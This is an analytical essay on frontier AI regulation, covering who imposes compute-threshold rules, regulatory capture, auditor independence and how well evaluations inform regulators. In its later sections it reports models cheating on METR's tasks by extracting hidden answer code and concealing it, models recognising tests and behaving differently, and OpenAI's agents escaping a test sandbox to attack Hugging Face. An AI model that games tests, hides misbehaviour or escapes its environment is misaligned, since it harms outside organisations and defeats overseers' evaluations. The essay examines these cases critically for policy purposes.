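### One threshold imposed in three ways

A thought experiment can separate the quality of a rule from the authority behind it. Suppose a rule requires every model trained with more than 10^26 operations to be tested for how much it would help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers may not release a model that gives significant help unless they add strong safeguards. The test would make the same errors no matter who imposed the rule.

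In the first version, a company sets the rule for its own models. It can act quickly and correct a faulty test within days. But its competitors can ignore the rule, and the company can rewrite it when following it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause training. People who might die in an attack and scientists who lose access to a useful model have no right to object.

A president could instead impose the same rule by executive order. It would cover every developer in the country, and voters would know whom to blame. A court could decide whether the president had the power to issue it, which for Executive Order 14110 would have meant examining the Defense Production Act of 1950. But the president would not have to hold a hearing or answer critics, and the next president could revoke the order in a day.

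If a legislature passes the rule after public hearings, opponents can testify, propose a different threshold and see how each member voted. The rule also binds the president. Critics who lose the vote can later use the record of the hearings to reopen the question. But a bad threshold may stay in force for years while the legislature is busy with other things.

The third version differs from the first in who must obey the rule, who can demand an explanation, and who can change it, but the test is no more accurate. Hearings can add authority even if they leave every word unchanged, provided the members understood the alternatives and could have chosen one. If they did not understand what 10^26 meant, the statute has little more than the outward form of law, which Abiri calls thin legality.

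SB 53 combines the first version and the third. California's legislature required large developers by statute to publish and follow a safety framework, but each company still sets its own limits on danger, such as how much help with a weapon is too much.

### Assemblies, reviews and reasons

Cremer and Kemp favour citizens' assemblies as the remedy. Organisers choose members by lot so that they resemble the population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Cremer and Kemp want policies on catastrophic risk to pass through such assemblies and then win approval from a wider group of citizens. They cite theoretical work and computer simulations in which diverse groups solved problems better than less diverse groups of more able individuals. They also note that assemblies on climate change have recommended extensive reforms.

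The simulations don't show that 100 randomly chosen people could judge a virology test. An assembly is better suited to questions of value, such as how long people would wait for a useful model if the delay made an attack less likely. It would also need safeguards, because whoever writes the question and selects the expert witnesses could steer the result, which is the problem the assembly is meant to solve. Its recommendations would not be binding until a legislature adopted them.

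Changing how the field is funded could widen the range of experts available to an assembly or a legislature, though those experts would still be unelected. In a forum post after the paper appeared, Cremer urged effective altruists to break up their big funding bodies, make funding decisions transparent and pay for work that criticises them.

People may stop examining a threshold once it is law. Scheduled reviews would force officials to defend it again and give groups that missed the first debate a chance to take part. But companies can also use each review to weaken the rule, and they can usually afford to attend every one.

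The FDA can base new reviews of an AI device on how the device changes rather than on a calendar. A manufacturer can describe in advance how its device may change after approval. Changes within those limits can go ahead, and others need a new review. Rost suggests similar limits for frontier safety policies. Under such limits, Anthropic would have had to involve a regulator before dropping its pledge to pause, a step SB 53 does not require. Rost warns that the method would work less well for a model that can recognise a test and change its behaviour.

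A duty to give reasons is the easiest remedy to introduce. Abiri cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler showing that people are more willing to accept decisions, even unfavourable ones, when authorities explain them clearly. Abiri suggests that officials publish stable principles and send short letters giving their reasons when a decision has serious consequences. They do not have to explain every calculation. For a compute threshold, they would explain why they chose the number, which alternatives they rejected and how a developer can argue that its model is harmless. But an explanation is of little use to the developer if the body that receives its complaint can't change the decision.

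The Bank of England has such a duty. If inflation misses the 2% target by more than one percentage point, its governor must write an open letter to the government explaining what went wrong and what the bank will do about it. Whenever hackers used a model that had passed by falling below the NSA's classified threshold, the agency's director could write a similar letter without revealing any test questions.

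## Whether the rules serve the companies they govern

A rule can serve the firms it governs even when an elected legislature passes it openly and by a large majority. For 40 years the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly the main routes, and it never approved a new major carrier, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Critics on the left and the right fear that tests and licences for frontier AI will protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition in the same way.

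### How capture would work

The argument that the rules serve the companies they govern has three premises. The first is that AI companies helped write the tests and the rules. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" (Shevlane et al., 2023) was written mostly by people who worked at AI companies, and SB 53 enforces safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. The second premise is that the largest companies can best afford to comply. The third is that they gain if their rivals can't, including developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. A leading company would then have a commercial reason to support rules that look like a burden on it.

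The second premise depends on fixed costs. Suppose a year of audits costs every developer $5 million. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). The audits would take less than 0.01% of that, but half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million a year.

All three premises can be true of a rule even if no company has captured it. Kahn argues that restaurant chains cope with hygiene rules more easily than family businesses do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. If the premises are true, companies have a motive and an opportunity to capture the rules, but judging whether they did so requires looking at what they asked for and what they got.

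### The charge from the left and from the right

In 2023 the Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji objected to requiring companies to get a government license before working on advanced AI. She told Politico, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that only some companies could cope with such a system, so it would entrench the ones already in the lead. She did not want less regulation, and rules on the present-day harms that concerned her would constrain the large companies' existing products.

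The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, made the case from the right in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers", which refers to the two groups that gained from bans on alcohol. The Baptists sincerely thought drinking was wrong, and the bootleggers made money selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen cast people who fear AI as the Baptists and executives who want protection from competitors as the bootleggers. His version is more plausible than a conspiracy because it doesn't require anyone in the existential-risk community to be dishonest.

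Senator Ted Cruz put more weight on Open Philanthropy's role. He has also pushed for Congress to override state AI laws. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* notes that the AI industry wanted this too, so his remedy would have pleased many of the companies he suspected.

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

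Sacks repeated the charge after leaving that job in March 2026. He compared a federal AI regulator to the DMV, the state offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues for model approval. When Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down together, Sacks told the companies to go ahead. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he also said they should stop seeking an exemption from antitrust law and an approval process that would replace product liability.

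Product liability lets people sue the maker of a product that injures them. Townhall prefers it to audits because liability costs a company more when its product does more harm, while an audit costs a small company about as much as a large one. The European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from December 9, 2026, so injured people won't have to prove that the maker was careless. Liability is a serious alternative for ordinary harms, but it is weaker against a catastrophe because no company could pay for millions of deaths and a court can act only after they have happened.

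### Exemptions for small developers

Mike Levine replied for Open Philanthropy that frontier rules would favour smaller developers, because they build less dangerous systems and could skip the requirements. Amodei (2025) gave Sacks a similar answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

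This answers the objection about fixed costs for most start-ups, which build products on other companies' models. It answers it less well for a newcomer that wants to train its own frontier model, because such a company could cross a compute threshold before it had much revenue. SB 53's revenue test would still exempt it from the heaviest duties, but a federal approval process based only on the size of the model would not.

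The strength of Raji's objection also depends on the kind of duty a rule imposes. A newcomer can publish a safety framework while it builds and sells its model, but a licensing system would make it wait for an official's permission. The objection is therefore much stronger against the licensing plans of 2023 than against SB 53.

Clark's opposition to licensing in 2023, which Anthropic's defenders can cite, is weak evidence of what the company wants now. Amodei's November 2026 proposal would let regulators block a frontier model's training or release, which is close to what Clark had opposed. Amodei has said that regulation's effect on competition depends on what the rules contain, and that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. A stock market listing would give Anthropic's investors more reason to care how regulation affects competition.

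### Open-weight models

Open-weight developers have little control over their models after release, and a revenue exemption can't solve that problem. A company that runs its model on its own computers can screen requests, ban users and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights can do none of this for copies that other people run, and users can train the safeguards away. A rule requiring continued control after release could therefore end open publication of the most capable models, even if it never mentioned open weights.

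*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that Sacks attacked efforts to label Chinese open-weight models as products of intellectual property theft. He said the label would scare American developers away from these models, and named two American start-ups, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that had built on one of them, Kimi K2.5. He accused Anthropic of wanting to avoid the competition.

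Amodei says he favours rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. Other large companies have gone further by signing an open letter in defence of open weights. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft organised the letter in July 2026 and that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Many of these firms have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent those chips out.

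Open-weight developers would lose out, but that doesn't prove regulatory capture. Nobody can recall published weights, so a dangerous open model is harder to contain than a dangerous closed one. A regulator could justify stricter rules for publishing a model's weights if tests showed that the model gave significant help with a biological weapon. Applying the same rules to every open model, including those far weaker than closed models already on sale, would look much more like protection for Anthropic and OpenAI.

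### Who fought over SB 1047

Most of the leading companies opposed SB 1047, the strict California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. If strict rules helped these companies, they should have supported it.

| Who | Position on SB 1047 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Congress should set the rules; a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California |
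| Meta | Opposed | Liability would discourage companies from releasing open models |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, investors in start-ups | Opposed | Burdens on start-ups and open-source developers |
| Fei-Fei Li, Stanford computer scientist | Opposed | Harm to academic research and open-source work |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then gave qualified support | After changes, the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
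| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | Supported | Governments regulate other products that could endanger the public |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, AI researchers | Supported | The risks were serious and the requirements modest |

Google also opposed the bill, while more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting it. This split is evidence against the simplest version of the capture argument, in which large companies jointly support strict rules. It doesn't rule out that Anthropic stood to benefit, because a company can gain from a rule that its competitors dislike.

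Anthropic's amendments are better evidence of what it wanted. It asked legislators to drop a proposed new state agency and to penalise developers mainly after a disaster, rather than for inadequate precautions before one. Legislators made changes along these lines. A company trying to keep out newcomers would hardly have asked for a weaker barrier. But Anthropic was still trying to soften a rule that would have governed it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls the weakening of regulation to suit an industry "corrosive capture", and the dispute over SB 1047 is closer to that than to the airline case.

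### The executive order of May 2026

Large companies were again on both sides in May 2026, when Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg called Trump to object to his planned order on testing before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary plan. Trump postponed the signing when some invited executives were already travelling to Washington, as Kahn reported that month.

Sacks had attended official briefings earlier that week and reportedly said he would not oppose the plan. He then told Trump that voluntary testing could become licensing in practice and that a later president could make it compulsory. Trump explained that he didn't want to do anything that might cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

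Musk had supported a compulsory law in 2024 but now opposed a voluntary one. He and Zuckerberg were both developing models that the government would have asked to test. Company owners had helped to weaken the order that Trump signed in June by lobbying privately, and the companies that Sacks accused of regulatory capture had been on the losing side.

The government also controlled Anthropic more tightly than OpenAI, its main rival. The White House reportedly blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but the government did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access. Such informal control can distort competition more than a published rule, because officials can treat similar companies differently without explaining why.

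### Money in the 2026 elections

The companies and their investors then spent heavily on the November elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, wanted light federal rules, while Public First supported candidates who favoured stricter ones. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* gives the amounts raised, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the spending and results.

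| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Anthropic, which gave half the money | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Raised before the election | $80 million | $125 million |
| Spent | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |

The number of winners is a poor measure of either group's influence. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, and that both groups largely stayed out of most general elections after fighting in the primaries. Some winners also disagreed with their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds in the race for governor of Florida, and he later publicly supported state AI regulation.

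The clearest contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. Bores lost, which angered OpenAI's employees so much that Brockman cancelled a second planned gift of $25 million. Public First had more success with Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two frontier AI bills, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote a Colorado AI law.

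Anthropic's political spending fits the capture argument and a sincere belief that AI needs rules equally well, since a company with either motive would support the same candidates. Leading the Future's donors also had a financial interest in the result. Those who want weaker rules have a further advantage in Congress because they need to block a bill at only one stage, while its supporters must get it through both houses and past the president.

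### How testers depend on developers

Companies could also benefit from a strict law if they controlled the people checking their compliance. METR has become the best-known outside tester of frontier models. It raised $71 million in donations in six months and accepts no money from the companies whose models it tests or from their employees, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta provide the access and computing credits it needs. Its staff include former employees of the first three, and some of its funders have ties to effective altruism.

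Sacks concluded that METR was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. Overlapping careers are hard to avoid in such a small field, because few people learn to test frontier models without working for a company that builds them. METR has also published unwelcome findings, including its view that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold for automated research. The more serious problem is that METR depends on companies for access, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR back.

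An investigation by METR and the non-profit Redwood Research shows how this can affect a report. They examined how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits. OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the third visit, after the researchers noticed gaps. OpenAI also redacted non-public information from the report.

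METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. They also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected what they drafted and redacted. The company did not need to pay them for its power over access to influence what the public read.

Employees can feel similar pressure. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI was right about the dismissals, that fear would make it harder for evaluators to learn about undocumented problems.

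### The example of the credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors paid for the ratings until around 1970, when the agencies began charging the companies that issued the debt. An issuer that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, so each agency had a reason to be generous. Regulators made the problem worse by writing ratings into their rules, which guaranteed demand even for inaccurate ratings.

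Before the financial crisis of 2008, the credit rating agencies gave their highest grade to many securities built from risky home loans. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that grade in 2006.

AI auditing could go wrong in the same way. If a law requires an audit but lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, an auditor that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient, since strict auditors lose customers. The pressure could be even greater than in finance because there are so few frontier developers, and an auditor with only five possible clients can't easily risk losing one. Investors also eventually learned which ratings were wrong, whereas years might pass without a catastrophe that exposed a bad AI audit.

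### Licensed auditors and private regulators

The FRONTIER Act would have a federal official license outside verifiers. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that this would create a market for safety expertise, most of which is now inside the AI companies. A licence could exclude unqualified auditors, and the threat of losing it would give the others a reason to be careful. But American regulators had recognised the leading credit-rating agencies since 1975, and that did not stop inflated ratings. A licensing law must also specify who chooses and pays the auditor.

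Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, proposed a different arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private organisations to set standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, but developers that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The government could withdraw a private regulator's licence if its oversight was careless.

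Ball's plan would let standards change faster than legislation and give companies a reason to accept oversight. But if developers could choose among several regulators, they might all choose the most lenient one, and the government would have to notice this before anything went wrong. The plan would also remove some of the legal liability that Sacks and Townhall rely on to discipline the companies, so the public would trade one protection for another of uncertain quality.

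### Paying auditors from a common fund

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that changing who pays auditors can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

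A levy on frontier developers could finance a similar fund. But random assignment would be harder because few organisations can test these models, and a judgement about a model is much more difficult to recheck than a measurement at a chimney. Public money also brings political pressure. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so a fund would need legal protection from ministers and presidents as well as from companies.

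### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman quickly made the same promise for OpenAI. Such access could reveal problems that a test of a finished model would miss. More than 200 researchers signed a letter setting minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

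Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies had been running a joint business group since December 2025. The researchers' letter had asked that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money, which would avoid this conflict.

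Another dispute was over who controlled publication. Reuters reported that in early October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, although Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without such control. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

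On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three test AI systems or study their behaviour, and Goodfire studies how they work internally. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell far short of Altman's promise. METR will examine misbehaviour in one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks on its first assessment and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

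Evaluators also can't read OpenAI's internal messages, and they need the company's involvement before having a substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a trial, but it leaves OpenAI to decide when the trial has gone far enough.

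Apollo's agreement with OpenAI contains the most useful protection, which is the right to explain how OpenAI's restrictions affect Apollo's report. Apollo's six evaluators can't publish what they learn from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but Apollo can report a refusal to confirm and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can also redact confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain the effect of those redactions too. A legislature could give every evaluator this right without deciding what any of the tests should contain.

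## Whether evaluations measure what regulators need to know

Even an evaluator free of every commercial pressure could run a test that gives a regulator little useful information. Regulators want to know whether a model will make serious harm more likely once people use it. A test only produces a score on a set of tasks, and officials must make several inferences to get from that score to a decision.

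### From a score to a decision

Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions in a virology exam correctly. To restrict the model on this evidence, a regulator must infer that it understands virology and hasn't just memorised the answers, which is a question of construct validity. The regulator must also assume that the testers elicited about as much ability as a determined user could, and that the model's knowledge would be of real help in a laboratory, where equipment fails and people make mistakes.

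Small doubts about each inference add up. If the regulator is 80% sure of each of the three, and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Even a regulator certain of all three would still have to decide how much added danger justifies a restriction.

### How scoring changed one result

A change in scoring can alter a result more than twentyfold, as METR (2026) found in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR gives models software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance P that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours is:

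P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "time horizon", the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. A model with a time horizon of ten hours should therefore complete about half of the tasks that take a person ten hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but also calculated the model's time horizon in two other ways.

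| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A law might place extra duties on any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about a working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual scoring but subject to those duties under either alternative, even though its behavior was the same.

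METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Long tasks were already scarce, since only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January update (METR 2026) took a person eight hours or more. An estimate of 270 hours is therefore an extrapolation far beyond the evidence.

The right way to score cheating depends on what the regulator wants to know. A model that steals the answer to an engineering problem hasn't shown it can do the engineering, so someone worried about automated AI research should count the attempt as a failure, while someone worried about hacking has reason to treat the theft as evidence of skill. A law that set a limit of 40 hours without naming the ability or the scoring method would let the testers decide who had to comply. Fixing the method in advance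 would help, though METR thinks the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the level of self-improvement that OpenAI's safety policy calls Critical. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a reasonable expert judgement, but a regulator could not reproduce it from the time horizon.

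The measurement had been more useful for a weaker model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated that model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The result was in line with the trend and supported METR's view that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessor.

### A test that gave usable warning

Britain's AISI got a clearer result in April 2026 from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. These puzzles test skills separately, but a real attack combines many of them, so AISI had built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish the attack.

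AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

This exercise has better construct validity than a written exam because the model has to carry out an attack rather than answer questions about one. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that AISI had used the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models on equal terms. AISI said that, unlike a real company's network, the simulated one had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts.

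AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had given it network access. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs. AISI's report described a specific danger and listed precautions for officials to act on, but it doesn't show that any government changed its policy because of the test.

### Why failure doesn't show that an ability is absent

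If a model completes a task without cheating, it has the ability to do so, at least under the conditions of the test. If it fails, the cause may be weak elicitation or bad luck, not a lack of ability. If a model has a chance p of succeeding at each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers can find the highest success rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing only failures by solving:

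(1 − p)^n = 0.05

A model that failed all ten attempts could still have a success rate of about 26%. At that rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 78% of the time. On a defended network the attacker might do worse, because the first failure could alert the defenders.

Repeating a test reduces the effect of luck but doesn't solve the problem of elicitation, which is getting a model to show its full ability. AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens in each attempt, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker willing to pay for more computing power might get better results from the model than AISI did.

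The model also failed to complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems on the way to the equipment. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

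The newer version may have gained the ability through further training, so its success doesn't prove that the earlier version had it. But if a regulator had approved "Claude Mythos Preview" because the earlier version failed the test, a newer version that passed would soon have had the same name.

People can also mistake an untested ability for an absent one. AISI wrote that it could not "say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, because it had not tested the model on any. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported this as a finding that the model "can’t reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks".

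### Novices in a real laboratory

A model can provide information that its users are unable to put into practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 used the internet without AI, while the other 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

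The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted, without guidance from staff, laboratory tasks similar to those involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the study is not known to cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance could produce. Yet leading models were already outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. A regulator who treated those test scores as a measure of how much the models helped novices would probably have overestimated the danger.

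Hong and colleagues suggest that the written tests don't represent novices well. Experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily by watching someone.

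AI may still have helped, however. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded, which left the trial too small to detect a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the improvement only about 36% of the time.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, though this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When the researchers combined the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have somewhat reduced participants' chance of success or more than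 doubled it.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. Models and users have improved since 2025, and the trial measured ordinary novices, not the most skilled or best-equipped attackers. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Trials with people are better evidence of real use than written tests, but they take so long that developers may have replaced the models by the time the results appear.

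### Choosing a threshold

Even with an exact estimate of 1.4, a regulator would not know whether that was enough help to require safeguards. The standard in Anthropic's policy is whether a model can "significantly" help someone make a weapon, and people can reasonably disagree about what "significantly" means.

The answer depends partly on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let q be the chance that safeguards prevent a disaster, H the harm it would cause and C the cost of the safeguards. In a simple comparison of costs and benefits, safeguards are worthwhile if:

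q × H > C

Suppose the safeguards would cost $100 million, mostly by delaying useful research, and the disaster would cost $100 billion. The safeguards would be worthwhile if they had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the disaster.

The usual test of statistical significance limits how often researchers announce effects that aren't real. A regulator guarding against mass deaths also has to worry about missing a real effect, so it would be a mistake to wait for a small trial to prove that a model is dangerous. The same regulator should want stronger evidence when the harm is minor or the safeguard would block a great deal of useful work.

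### Why evaluators want deeper access

Tests of dispositions are also limited because models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. A good result from a model capable of deception is therefore weaker evidence that it will behave well after release, as Apollo Research (2026) points out.

METR found some reassurance in GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour. OpenAI had noticed the model cheating and concealing it, and had told METR, which suggested that the company would also notice more serious problems. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR said that, without deep access to the developer's internal systems, ordinary pre-release testing could not determine whether it had.

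Many outside testers have only "black-box" access, which means they can send a model requests and read its answers but can't examine how it works. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that outsiders need to study a model's internal workings to find hidden risks. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR went further in October and said that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

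OpenAI's agreements with evaluators in November went some way towards this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that evaluators can see some source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will use its access to investigate how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. This is a direct check of construct validity, but only for tests of dispositions, not of dangerous capabilities.

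Developers worry that outsiders will leak their secrets, and evaluators have to keep their test questions secret from developers. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that testing arrangements must protect both sides. Apollo Research suggests that an independent evaluator could study confidential material and publish only the conclusion. That would protect the developer's secrets, but the public would have to trust an evaluator whose evidence it couldn't see.

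Evaluators also need time and staff to use what they are given. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones.

### Tests that harmed outside organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and use flaws in software, when its agents escaped their isolated test environment. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days. The agents opened five customer datasets whose names suggested a connection to the test, and the investigators believe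 they were looking for its answers.

The attack harmed an outside company and also undermined the measurement, for the same reason as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests.

Google, Anthropic and Meta have also confirmed that models escaped their test environments, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Some other incidents happened during training, including the intrusion into an Australian government health website. In another training run, on September 20, OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes, but staff didn't stop the run until two hours later.

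California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which in California means harming a community or a considerable number of people. The complaint says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Smalley's (2026) *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* reports that Bonta also alleges OpenAI refused to give his office details of all the incidents.

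OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court had ruled on the allegations when the case was filed.

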